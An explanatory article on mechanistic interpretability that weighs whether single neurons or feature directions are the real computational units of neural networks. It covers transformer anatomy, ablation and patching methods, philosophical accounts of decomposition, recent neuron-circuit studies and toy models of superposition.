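# Whether neural network components are real functional units or artefacts of the analysis method

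## What counts as a functional unit

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic operations that turns an input, such as a sentence or an image, into an output, such as a guess at the next word. An automatic training procedure adjusts the numbers that govern these operations, called weights, until the outputs fit a large set of examples. There are often billions of weights. Engineers choose the training procedure and the network's general layout, but nobody decides what any single weight is for. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to explain how the computations inside a trained network produce its behaviour.

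A researcher may report that one neuron responds to French text, or that a few components together copy a name from earlier in a sentence. Such a report assumes that the neuron or group of components is a real unit of the network's own computation. It may instead be an artefact that the method of analysis would have produced anyway, or the result of one of many equally good ways to divide the same computation. Some researchers hold that individual neurons are the real units. Others favour directions, which are weighted combinations of many neurons or coordinates. Still others propose larger or differently shaped objects, and some doubt that any one division is more correct than the rest.

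The disagreement is older than language models. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), goes back to 1986, when Geoffrey Hinton and co-workers described concepts as patterns spread over many units. But when researchers in the 2010s inspected text-processing networks by hand, they found single neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets and line length.

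### The parts of a transformer

Most of the recent evidence comes from transformers, the architecture behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and assigns each token a vector, which is simply a list of numbers. That vector is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. It has hundreds of coordinates in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one, according to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. The stream does no processing of its own. At any depth its value is a plain sum:

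stream = initial token vector + all attention outputs so far + all MLP outputs so far

Researchers think they can take transformers apart in large part because this sum lets them isolate what each component added. The formula leaves out a rescaling step called normalisation, and it doesn't show that what a late layer adds depends on what earlier layers added.

Each layer has two stages. In the first, several attention heads run in parallel. For the current token, each head computes a set of weights over that token and the ones before it, then adds a weighted mixture of information from those tokens' streams to the current token's stream. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes heads as moving information between tokens, and the second stage, the MLP layer, as working within one token's stream. A head works in a small space, often of 64 or 128 dimensions.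 Attention is usually written as joining the heads' results end to end and multiplying them by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues showed that this is equivalent to multiplying each head's result by its own block of the matrix and adding the products separately, so each head is a distinct part of the architecture.

An attention head may not be a distinct part of the computation. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* describes transformers trained on artificial sequences in which several hidden factors evolve independently, so that the correct computation is known in advance. The models kept the factors in orthogonal subspaces of the residual stream, but the heads did not have to divide the work by factor. The task constrained only the sum of the heads' contributions, and many divisions of the work give the same sum.

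The MLP layer (for "multi-layer perceptron") expands the stream into a much longer list of hidden numbers, applies a nonlinear function to each of them, and projects the result back. A formula in *Failure by Interference* (2025) isolates the role of a single neuron:

MLP(x) = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … + mₙvₙ, where mᵢ = σ(x · kᵢ)

Neuron i takes the dot product of the incoming vector x and its input weights kᵢ, and applies the nonlinearity σ to get a single number, its activation mᵢ. It then adds its fixed output vector vᵢ, scaled by mᵢ, to the stream. Many newer models use a gated version, in which the activation is the product of two such dot products, only one of which passes through σ. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024), which analyses gated models, notes that people also use "neuron" for a single coordinate of any activation vector. The stricter usage limits the word to the hidden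 units of the MLP layer, for a reason that the rotation example below explains.

An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons that have written to the stream therefore outnumber its dimensions 100 to 1.

A direction is a fixed weighted combination of coordinates. In a layer with two neurons, the direction (0.6, 0.8) stands for 0.6 times the first activation plus 0.8 times the second. A neuron is the special case (1, 0) or (0, 1). A feature is a property of the input that the network is supposed to represent, such as the language of a text. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) complain that researchers use "feature" both for the thing represented and for the internal item that represents it. Philosophers call the first the content and the second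 the vehicle. The dispute over units is about vehicles. Two researchers can agree that a model represents French and still disagree about whether a neuron or a direction represents it.

### Why some coordinates are special

Suppose a hidden layer has no nonlinearity. The first matrix, W₁, turns the input x into hidden numbers, and the second, W₂, turns those into the output W₂W₁x. If we rotate the hidden coordinates by a matrix R and build the reverse rotation into the next layer, the matrices become RW₁ and W₂R⁻¹. The rotations cancel, so the output W₂R⁻¹RW₁x still equals W₂W₁x for every input, but each hidden coordinate now holds a different number. If the seventh coordinate seemed to encode plural nouns before the rotation, it will generally hold a mixture of the old coordinates afterwards. Both networks compute the same function, so that function gives no reason to prefer either set of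 coordinates.

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) make the same argument about word embeddings, the vectors that represent words, using any invertible matrix instead of a rotation. The argument also applies to the residual stream, because rotating the stream along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it leaves the model's behaviour unchanged.

A nonlinearity breaks the symmetry. The simplest is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. If the two hidden numbers are z = (1, −1), ReLU gives (1, 0). Rotating z anticlockwise by 45 degrees first gives (√2, 0). ReLU leaves this unchanged because neither number is negative, and rotating back returns (1, −1). The results differ because ReLU acts on each coordinate separately and the rotation changed the coordinates. One can still reorder the neurons, or multiply each by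 a positive constant and compensate in the next matrix, but no other linear change of coordinates preserves what ReLU does to every input.

Researchers call a set of coordinates a privileged basis when the architecture treats its axes differently from all others. The hidden layer of an MLP has a privileged basis and the residual stream does not, which is why, in the stricter usage, the hidden layer has neurons and the residual stream has only directions. The stream can still have meaningful directions, but researchers have to find them without relying on the coordinate axes, for instance by subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "woman".

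A privileged basis makes it sensible to ask what a neuron does, and makes training somewhat more likely to align features with neurons, but it doesn't guarantee that they align. The privilege can be weak. For example, ReLU leaves both the hidden vector (3, 1) and its 45-degree counterclockwise rotation unchanged, so for that input the neuron axes are no more special than the rotated ones. The axes matter only to the extent that real inputs push activations across the point where the nonlinearity bends. Even then, training may spread a feature over several neurons.

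Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things, such as pictures of cats and cars. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) lists three possible explanations. First, the features may lie at an angle to the neuron axes. Second, noise during training, such as the random switching-off of neurons, may encourage redundant copies. Third, under the superposition hypothesis, the layer may hold more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. All three are compatible with a privileged basis.

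### Ablation, patching and probing

In ablation, researchers remove a component by replacing its activation with zero, its average, or its value on another input, then measure how the network's output changes. In *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*, an early DeepMind study, Morcos and Barrett (2018) motivated work on individual neurons by comparing them to the gears of a clock. The choice of replacement affects the result. If a neuron's activation is normally around 5, setting it to zero deletes information but also exposes later layers to a value they may never have encountered in training. The resulting damage may come from that unfamiliar value rather than from the lost information. Using averages or values from other inputs reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

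Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a model into another. In an example from *PatchLens* (2026), the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in" leads a model to "Paris", and "The Colosseum is in" leads it to "Rome". The experimenter runs both prompts, then runs the Colosseum prompt again with the activation at one layer and one token position overwritten by the stored value from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer moves towards "Paris", that activation was enough to cause the change in that context. Researchers often measure the change by the difference between the two answers' logits, the raw scores that a model turns into probabilities. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) note in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the technique is also called causal tracing, interchange intervention and resample ablation.

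A patch with no effect is harder to interpret. If the output changes only when two sites change together, patching either one alone does nothing, and *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) proves that single-site patching cannot detect whole classes of such interactions. A patch with no effect therefore does not, in general, show that the relevant information was elsewhere, although *PatchLens* interprets it that way.

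Probing looks for functional units without changing the network. A researcher might label ten thousand sentences by whether the subject is plural, record the activations at some layer for each one, and train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the label from the activations. The researcher then tests the probe on new sentences. A linear probe is a direction plus a threshold, so if it predicts accurately, the direction is a candidate unit. High accuracy shows that the information can be read from the activations, but not that any later layer uses it.

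This difference between observing and intervening has a basis in the interventionist account of causation from philosophy, which *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) applies to neural networks. On this account, a claim that a part matters causally is a claim about what would change if one altered it. Ablation and patching can test such claims because they alter parts, which probing alone does not do.

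### Decomposition and localisation

Biologists and neuroscientists had to decide what counts as a functional part long before transformers existed. The standard philosophical account of how they did so, Bechtel and Richardson's *Discovering Complexity* (1993), describes two strategies that life scientists use to find mechanisms. *Dynamics and Decomposition* (Bechtel, 1997) defines decomposition as identifying the "component tasks" that a system must perform, and localisation as finding the components that carry them out. Paul Broca was localising a whole ability when he attributed articulate speech to one area of the frontal cortex in 1861. Carl Wernicke then split language into several tasks and assigned them to different areas. Later researchers found feedback between areas and came to see them as distinct parts in constant interaction.

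A system can be decomposed in two ways, and the results may not match. Ylikoski, in *The heuristic of decomposition and localization*, distinguishes structural decomposition, which starts from the physical parts, from functional decomposition, which starts from the system's task and breaks it into subtasks. Localisation is the hypothesis that a given part performs a given subtask. A transformer's structural parts are known because engineers wrote the code, and perhaps this makes it tempting to assume that its functional parts are the same. Rabiza (2026), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, argues that single neurons often fall short as explanatory units because each does simple arithmetic that reveals little about its contribution to the whole.

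Bechtel's best illustration of a mismatch between subtasks and parts is James Watt's governor, which keeps a steam engine at a steady speed. It has a spindle and two hinged arms, which swing outwards as the flywheel speeds up and thereby close the steam valve. A computer program could also regulate the engine through a series of separate operations, but someone who looked for the program's subtasks in Watt's device would not find them. Each part of the governor still does a job, but one learns the jobs by studying the arms and the valve. The same may hold for a language model. "Find the subject, check its number, choose the verb ending" is a reasonable analysis of grammatical agreement, but the network may not divide the work that way.

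Both strategies assume that the system is what the economist Herbert Simon called nearly decomposable, meaning that the behaviour of components depends more on causal interactions within their subsystem than on interactions between subsystems. This assumption can fail. In *Constraints on localization and decomposition as explanatory strategies in the biological sciences*, Silberstein and Chemero argue that systems neuroscience already contains explanations that violate both strategies. Ylikoski is more hopeful. He argues that researchers often learn more from a failed localisation than from a successful one, because it shows them that their list of subtasks was wrong or too coarse. He also rejects some critics' requirements that a localised function occupy one continuous region and that a region serve only one function. The strategy does require that each component's own operation make sense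 when studied apart from the rest.

Philosophers disagree about how strict the criteria for a part should be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) describes Stuart Glennan's strict view that it should be possible, in principle, to take a part out and examine it in another context. It also reports the common position that a mechanism's boundaries depend on the phenomenon being explained, so a different phenomenon may require a different set of parts. Taken further, this position becomes an argument that no single decomposition is correct.

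### Five tests of a real unit

The points above suggest tests for whether a unit is real, but not a definition of "real unit" that every side would accept. Most of these tests have a counterpart in the evaluation framework that Barez and colleagues propose for interpretability claims.

A real unit should have a brief description, such as "active on French text", rather than a list of four hundred unrelated triggers. The description must also have predictive value, which Barez and colleagues would measure by how much better people forecast the model's behaviour with it than without it. Of the five tests, this one depends most on the observer. A network that predicts how proteins fold might have a unit for a chemical regularity that nobody has a word for yet, and that unit would fail the test until chemists could describe the regularity.

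The network should use the component, and the evidence for this has to come from interventions. If ablating a component cuts accuracy on a task from 80% to 20%, the survey's necessity score is 1 − 20/80, or 0.75. Its sufficiency score is the share of the original performance that remains when everything outside the component is disabled. A direction found by a probe can track sentence length with 95% accuracy and still fail this test, because removing it changes nothing.

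A functional unit should be specific to its function. Ablating an entire early layer will wreck a model's French, along with its arithmetic and spelling. This shows that the model uses the layer, but not that the layer is specific to French. Barez and colleagues measure specificity by dividing the effect on the target behaviour by the summed effects on the target and a set of control behaviours, so an effect of 0.4 on French and 0.1 on each of four other tasks gives 0.4/0.8, or one half. The score depends on which controls the researcher includes. Neuropsychologists have a stronger test, the double dissociation, in which one injury impairs task A but spares B, while another does the reverse. Even this is not conclusive. Bechtel cites work from 1996 in which single networks, without two separate pathways, produced double dissociations when damaged.

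A functional unit should recur across random seeds, datasets and methods. This test is based on an idea of William Wimsatt's, and Eronen's *Robustness and Reality* defends a version of it, on which we are justified in believing that something is real in so far as we can detect, measure or produce it in a variety of independent ways. If three methods each have a one-in-five chance of misleading, and their errors are independent, the chance that all three mislead is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, under 1%. But two copies of the same tool, run on the same activations, share most of their biases, so their agreement is weaker evidence. Restarting the analysis tool from a new seed on a fixed network tests the tool. Retraining the network tests whether different networks learn the same unit, which is a stricter requirement, because a unit could be real in one model and absent from another trained the same way.

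Last, a proposed functional unit should beat a null baseline, which is the same analysis run on something random. Barez and colleagues recommend comparing an ablation with the ablation of random components of the same size. Without such a comparison, their own sufficiency score can mislead. If the intact model scores 80% on a yes-or-no task, a model reduced to guessing still scores 50%, so a component that does nothing gets a sufficiency of 0.625. Finding the same pattern with every seed and in every dataset doesn't rule out an artefact either, because the method may impose that pattern on any data. Only a run on random data, or on an untrained network, will reveal this.

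Some of these tests matter more than others. A component that the network does not use is not a functional unit, even if it is easy to describe, and a score that random components match is not evidence that a component is one. Failing the brevity test is less serious, since it may reflect the limits of human vocabulary. Failing the specificity test may only mean that the component has several functions, which Ylikoski allows. Much of the disagreement among the four camps comes from treating success on one test as success on another, most often by taking a readable description as proof that the network uses the component.

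## The case for neurons as the units

A model's architecture defines its neurons, so researchers don't need an analysis method to find them. The nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, and anyone with the weights can compute exactly what a neuron receives and what it adds to the residual stream. Most researchers nevertheless stopped treating neurons as units because so many looked polysemantic. Since late 2025, researchers at the research organisation Transluce, the interpretability company Goodfire and the AI developer Anthropic have argued that this was premature.

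*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) lists three findings that would have refuted this view: that single neurons rarely play an identifiable role and only clusters or directions do, that each neuron fires strongly on inputs that no short description covers, and that the descriptions are too vague to predict when a neuron fires. A neuron that had a role only in combination with hundreds of others would still be a real part of the architecture, but it would be the wrong unit for an explanation.

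### Inside a gated neuron

The gated design in many current language models is called SwiGLU. Each neuron has two vectors of input weights and one output vector. For an input x from the residual stream, the neuron computes:

gate: g = w_gate · x

up-projection: u = w_up · x

activation: a = SiLU(g) × u

addition to the stream: a × w_down

SiLU multiplies g by a number between 0 and 1 that rises with g. It leaves large positive values almost unchanged and shrinks large negative ones almost to zero. If u is 2 and g is 3, SiLU(g) is about 2.86 and the activation is about 5.7. If g is −3 instead, SiLU(g) is about −0.14 and the activation is about −0.28. The gate therefore controls whether the neuron contributes much, and when it does, u scales the contribution and sets its sign.

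A neuron's w_down is fixed, and only its multiplier depends on the input. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) therefore treats a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector". The term refers to the steering vectors that researchers add to the residual stream to change a model's behaviour.

Because u can be negative, the activation can be too. A negative activation pushes the stream in the direction opposite to w_down. If adding w_down makes "hot" more likely and "cold" less likely, a negative activation does the reverse. A ReLU neuron cannot do this, since its activation never falls below zero. Researchers call the two ends of a gated neuron's range its poles.

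A neuron's positive and negative poles also respond to different inputs. When the gate is well open, SiLU(g) is close to g, so the activation is roughly g × u, which equals ((u + g)² − (u − g)²)/4. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, show that strong positive activations come from inputs along the sum of w_up and w_gate, and strong negative ones from inputs along their difference. These two directions are nearly at right angles, so Shabalin and Piotrowski count every neuron as two candidate units. A list of triggers that ignores the activation's sign combines two sets of inputs, and can make a neuron look polysemantic when each pole responds to only one kind of input.

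One neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, makes the token "John" more likely on two seemingly unrelated prompts, one about the password cracker John the Ripper and the other about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's gate is open only when its activation is negative, so the vector that promotes "John" is −w_down. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, note that an automated description of the neuron's triggers doesn't mention John. They conclude that researchers should look at what a neuron contributes as well as what makes it fire.

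### Cammarata's case from image models

Nick Cammarata made the most ambitious defence of neurons in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published by Goodfire in October 2026. He calls his position a working hypothesis. It reverses a view he helped to establish in *Zoom In* (2020), written with Chris Olah and others, which presented the founding example of superposition.

That example came from InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. A feature for cars in one layer appeared to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons in the next. Olah and Cammarata took this to mean that the network had stored "car" as a combination of dog neurons, from which later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now says that "nothing reads that combination". If he is right, the network wasn't storing "car" there for later use. He adds that this was the only such circuit he saw, and that to his knowledge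 nobody has published a second.

高 (2026) reports his alternative account for the Chinese technology site Leiphone in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*. After tracing gradients and ablating connections, Cammarata's team concluded that the supposed dog neurons detect symmetrical objects that face the camera, including cars seen from the front, and send their signal to both the car and the dog classification circuits. The original mistake came partly from feature visualisation, a technique that synthesises the image that activates a neuron most. InceptionV1's training data contained far more dogs than cars, and the technique kept producing images of dogs.

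The team reinterpreted another famous neuron, which responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars, as a detector of V shapes. Foxes' faces, flames and V-shaped jets of water from fireboats also activate it, while round objects push its activation in the negative direction.

The car circuit is the stronger of these two arguments because it concerns how the network uses a signal rather than what a person can name. If Cammarata is right, superposition loses its best-known natural example, but the theoretical argument for it doesn't depend on that example.

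InceptionV1's last layer had also discouraged researchers, who could interpret almost none of its neurons. Cammarata attributes this to faults in the architecture that made the later layers "overflow", and says weak tools made the problem look worse. With ordinary architectural improvements and the same model size and training data, he finds 99–100% of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes, and found that a single neuron covers many kinds of car in small versions, while larger ones have separate neurons for specific cars.

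The superposition hypothesis predicts that a network short of neurons will combine unrelated features. Cammarata tested this by cutting one layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retraining the network from scratch. All ten neurons were still interpretable, but they were broader. One neuron for curves and rings replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles. This is good evidence against the claim that any shortage of neurons produces arbitrary mixtures, but it is weaker evidence about rare features. The theory predicts overlap mainly for features that seldom occur together, and curves occur in almost every photograph. A network short of neurons might merge common shapes sensibly and still superpose rare features.

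Cammarata explains most remaining mixtures by what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron gains new triggers during training that extend its existing ones, and those are extended in turn. One language-model neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last triggers would call the neuron polysemantic, although each step was small. Under superposition, by contrast, many other groupings would have worked almost as well for the network, so a neuron's triggers need not have anything in common.

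A patient reader can connect almost any two things by a long enough chain, so a chain that someone constructs after training is weak evidence. Watching the offshoots appear in order during training is stronger evidence, and Cammarata says the pattern has held wherever he has looked. A suitable null baseline would be how often the same judges find an equally plausible chain in randomly assembled sets of triggers.

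The essay also reports an estimate, from preliminary audits of language models, that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job. The essay drew sharp objections. Chris Potts of Stanford considers it little more than a hunch, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thinks the claim stretches the word "readable" too far, according to the subheading of IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026). Hilton's figure and Cammarata's could both be roughly right, because someone can know what each of a million neurons responds to without knowing how they jointly produce an answer.

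### Circuits made of neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) addressed that second problem in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They asked how many neurons it takes to reproduce subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, a behaviour for which a standard benchmark exists. Each item pairs an opening such as "The parents" with a counterfactual, "The parent". The measure is the difference between the logits of the correct and incorrect verb forms, here "are" and "is". Harder items put a second noun between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars". For each of four sentence types, the team selected neurons using 300 pairs and tested them on 40 others.

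They tested a circuit by setting every neuron outside it to its average activation. Faithfulness is the share of the logit difference that survives:

faithfulness = (circuit only − everything ablated) / (intact model − everything ablated)

If the logit difference between the two verbs is 4 in the intact model, 0 in the fully ablated model and 3.8 for the circuit alone, the faithfulness is 0.95. A second score, completeness, applies the same formula to the model with the circuit ablated and everything else kept. It should be close to 0, because a good circuit contains every important component.

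Earlier studies found that neurons compared poorly with the latents of sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which are separate models trained to rewrite activations as sums of a few entries from a large dictionary. Arora and colleagues argue that those studies used the wrong numbers, because they took the MLP layer's output instead of its neurons' activations. The output is the sum of each neuron's activation times its output vector, w_down. It is a vector in the residual stream, whose coordinates have no privileged status. In the model Arora and colleagues studied, a layer's 14,336 neurons all write to the same 4,096 coordinates, so a circuit needs many coordinates to capture the effect of a few neurons. When they used the activations themselves, circuits became about 100 times smaller.

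The other change concerned how to choose the neurons. The model has nearly 460,000 of them, too many to ablate one by one, so researchers estimate each neuron's importance from gradients. The score is the change in the neuron's activation between the two inputs, multiplied by the rate at which the logit difference changes with that activation. Because this rate may vary between the two inputs, a common method called integrated gradients averages it over several intermediate points, ten in this study, but the method is slow and noisy in deep networks.

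Arora and colleagues used a method called RelP, which needs only one backward pass through the network. For each input, it treats the attention weights, the divisor in normalisation, and the factor between 0 and 1 inside SiLU as constants, which leaves mostly addition and multiplication. In a gated neuron with that factor fixed at s, the activation is s × g × u. The ordinary gradient calculation would credit the whole activation once to g and again to u, so RelP halves each credit to make the total correct. The team used these simplifications only to choose neurons. They evaluated the resulting circuits on the original model, where a bad choice would have shown up as low faithfulness.

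With integrated gradients, neuron circuits still had to be somewhat larger than SAE circuits. RelP closed the gap, even though the SAE circuits had the benefit of including the autoencoder's error as an extra component. About 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. Neurons also did well when the team selected them without counterfactual sentences.

These circuits have few neurons but are still complex. The test ablates only MLP neurons, so all the attention heads keep running. Starting from the top 1,000 neurons, the team also needed about 100,000 connections to exceed 80% faithfulness.

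### From Dallas to Austin

Agreement is a simple task, so Arora and colleagues also studied 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Answering takes two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Anthropic researchers had earlier found components for these steps in another model, using a trained substitute for its MLP layers. For the Dallas question, RelP selected 257 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The team chose 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups: capital, state, Dallas, Texas, "say a capital" and "say Austin".

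The team then multiplied each group's activations by a constant to see how the answer changed. Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capitals of other states. For every group except "state", five of the six, the top answer changed in ways that matched the group's description. By scaling a single neuron in the "say a capital" group to between zero and twice its normal activation, the team could change the top answer from the capital to the state in most of the 50 questions.

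This is better evidence than a readable description, because it shows that the model uses the neurons in the way their descriptions suggest. The agreement with Anthropic's groups is also some evidence, since both the model and the method were different. But the two results are not fully independent, because Arora and colleagues knew which groups to look for. They also left more than nine-tenths of the circuit's neurons out of the six groups.

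### What a second model adds

An SAE never reproduces activations perfectly. The difference between the original and the reconstruction is called the error term. If researchers discard it, they are explaining a slightly different network, but if they keep it, their explanation includes a part that nobody can interpret. Neurons don't create this problem, because their contributions sum exactly to the MLP layer's output.

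Researchers can also study neurons without training anything beyond the model itself. Arora and colleagues point out that following the same neurons through a model's training takes no extra computation, whereas applying learned dictionaries that way takes a lot. Shone and Dunlap compared the neurons of fine-tuned models with the same neurons in the originals to find hidden behaviours. In their tests, neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did. Neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

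A transcoder is a model trained to imitate an MLP layer using a few active latents at a time. Some of these latents may simply reproduce the layer's neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski searched 13 transcoders for latents whose input and output vectors both closely matched those of one neuron. These "neurons in disguise" were a minority of each transcoder's latents, but accounted for roughly half of all latent activity in the later layers.

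Neurons are exact only while all of them are kept, however. When Shabalin and Piotrowski kept just the most active neurons in each layer, predictions became poor, and they had to train a linear correction before the neurons outperformed transcoders. Learned latents were also much better at picking out specific word pairs. For 75.6% of 1,500 two-word phrases, the best transcoder latent fired on the phrase itself in the text that activated it most, compared with close to zero for neurons. Neurons also compared less well in early layers and at moderate activations.

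### Computations that involve many neurons

Tigges and colleagues argue that only a small fraction of neurons matter at any moment. This is important because even readable neurons might each explain little if a computation involved too many of them. In one model, they removed the weakest 92.2% of activations in the expert blocks, the parts of the MLP layers that the model switches on selectively for each token. Loss, a measure of prediction error, rose by just 2.9%.

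*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep for each token to stay within the same 2.9% rise. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Larger models are therefore not getting easier to explain in full. This doesn't refute the neuron view, because these neurons support everything the model does with a token, and any one behaviour may need far fewer.

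Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, looked for behaviours that depend on few neurons, without choosing the behaviours in advance. Across ten million text excerpts, they recorded which neurons in Llama-3.1-8B most influenced the next word, and grouped neurons that repeatedly appeared together. One group of six makes the model continue "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. The team measured how much removing neurons changed the model's predictions using KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of predictions are identical. Removing the six gave a median of 4.99. The team also tried keeping the six, plus four neurons from a small set that ranked among the most influential on more than a fifth of all excerpts, and removing the other 86,000 or so neurons in the same six layers. This gave 0.053.

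Such clear cases are uncommon. On new text, groups of up to 128 neurons accounted for the contribution of at least one layer in 10.3% of excerpts, compared with 3% for a random baseline. They accounted for the contributions of twelve or more layers in 3.3% of excerpts. Shilov and colleagues note that their method may have missed some groups, so the true figures could be higher. Factual knowledge seems to involve more neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. They also found that these neurons generally represent related concepts, so on their account a fact can be distributed across many neurons and still be readable.

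Removing any one of the six neurons in the "an" group has almost no effect because the others compensate, so each neuron fails the ablation test that the group passes. When neurons can replace one another like this, the group is a better candidate for the unit than any single neuron. But in a group that copies names from earlier text, removing one neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. Shilov and colleagues suggest that some groups may repeatedly reinforce one or two shared directions across layers. In those cases, the directions would describe the network's computation more simply than a list of the neurons that write to them.

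## The case for directions as the units

On this view, a network represents a feature by moving its activations along a fixed direction, and it uses many more directions than it has neurons. A neuron is a unit only when a feature's direction happens to line up with it. Elhage and colleagues, in their work on toy models, described such a representation as a sum:

h = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + … + xₙwₙ

Here h is the activation vector, xᵢ is how strongly feature i is present, and wᵢ is its direction.

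One argument for directions is that the next layer can easily detect features represented this way. A neuron's dot product measures how far its input extends along one direction, so any neuron in the next layer can detect a feature in a single step if that feature has a direction. A feature stored in a more complicated form would usually take extra layers to decode.

The argument for large numbers of directions is that most features are rare. Elhage and colleagues point out that language models have information about people with only a modest public presence, including some of the researchers themselves. Each of these people presumably comes up less than once in a million tokens, so a neuron reserved for one of them would almost never activate.

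### Five features in two dimensions

A space with n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another. A network that stores more than n features has to represent them with overlapping directions, an arrangement called superposition. The presence of one feature then produces false readings of others, known as interference. Superposition benefits the network when features are sparse, meaning usually absent, and when a nonlinearity can filter out most of the interference.

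The simplest toy model compresses a list of feature values x into fewer numbers and then tries to restore the list:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The columns of W are the features' directions. To read feature j, the network takes the dot product of h with wⱼ, adds a bias bⱼ, and applies ReLU.

Suppose five features share two dimensions, and their directions have length 1 and point to the corners of a regular pentagon, 72 degrees apart. If only feature 1 is present, with a value of 1, the dot products are:

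- feature 1: 1
- features 2 and 5, its neighbours: cos 72° = 0.309
- features 3 and 4: cos 144° = −0.809

ReLU removes the negative readings. A bias of −0.309 brings the neighbours' readings down to zero, so only feature 1 remains. The bias also reduces the correct reading to 0.691, but longer directions can make up for this. With a length of 1.203 and a bias of −0.447, feature 1 reads 1 and its neighbours still read 0. This correction is exact only at full strength, and a feature with a value of 0.5 reads 0.276.

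The scheme can fail badly when two features are present together. With directions of length 1, features 1 and 3 add up to a vector that points exactly along feature 2, with a length of 0.618. After the bias, the network outputs 0.309 for feature 2, which is absent, and zero for features 1 and 3, which are present. No other method of reading h could distinguish this case from feature 2 alone at a strength of 0.618, because both produce the same vector. How much this matters depends on sparsity. If each feature is present 5% of the time, independently of the rest, two or more occur together on only 2.3% of inputs, compared with 81% if each is present half the time.

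Interference is much weaker in spaces with many dimensions. If we rotate the axes so that one of two random unit vectors in n dimensions lies along the first axis, their dot product is the other vector's first coordinate. The squares of that vector's n coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages 1/n, and the typical overlap is about 1/√n. In a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions, that is 1/64, or about 0.016. If 100 other features are present at full strength and their overlaps have random signs, the total interference is only about √100 × 0.016 = 0.16, roughly half of what a single neighbour causes in the pentagon.

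The number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, but a network also has to recover the features it represents. Elhage and colleagues applied a limit from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse vectors from a small number of measurements. This limit implies that the number of recoverable features is at most proportional to the number of dimensions, with a larger multiplier when features are rarer.

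### What the toy models showed in 2022

Before 2022, superposition in this sense was mostly speculation. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks on synthetic data. They controlled how often each feature was absent and its "importance", meaning how much an error on that feature counted.

Without a ReLU, the networks stored only the most important features, one per dimension, however sparse the data. With a ReLU, the number they stored depended on sparsity. With five features and two dimensions, a network trained on features that were always present stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon.

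To separate the effects of sparsity and importance, the team gave networks two features to store in one dimension and varied the second feature's importance from a tenth to ten times that of the first. A network could ignore the second feature, give it the whole dimension, or store both with opposite signs, which works unless both occur at once. Networks stored both only when the features were sparse, and the best solution changed abruptly from one arrangement to another. Networks also tended to put features that never occurred together in opposite directions, and features that always occurred together at right angles so that they didn't interfere with each other.

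In another experiment, the team trained networks with 40 hidden ReLU neurons to compute the absolute values of 100 features. When the features were dense, each neuron handled one feature. When they were extremely sparse, every neuron was highly polysemantic. In between, the most important features usually had their own neurons, while other neurons handled several features each. This shows that networks can compute with features in superposition as well as store them. It also means that, within the same layer, neurons could be the right units for some features and directions for others.

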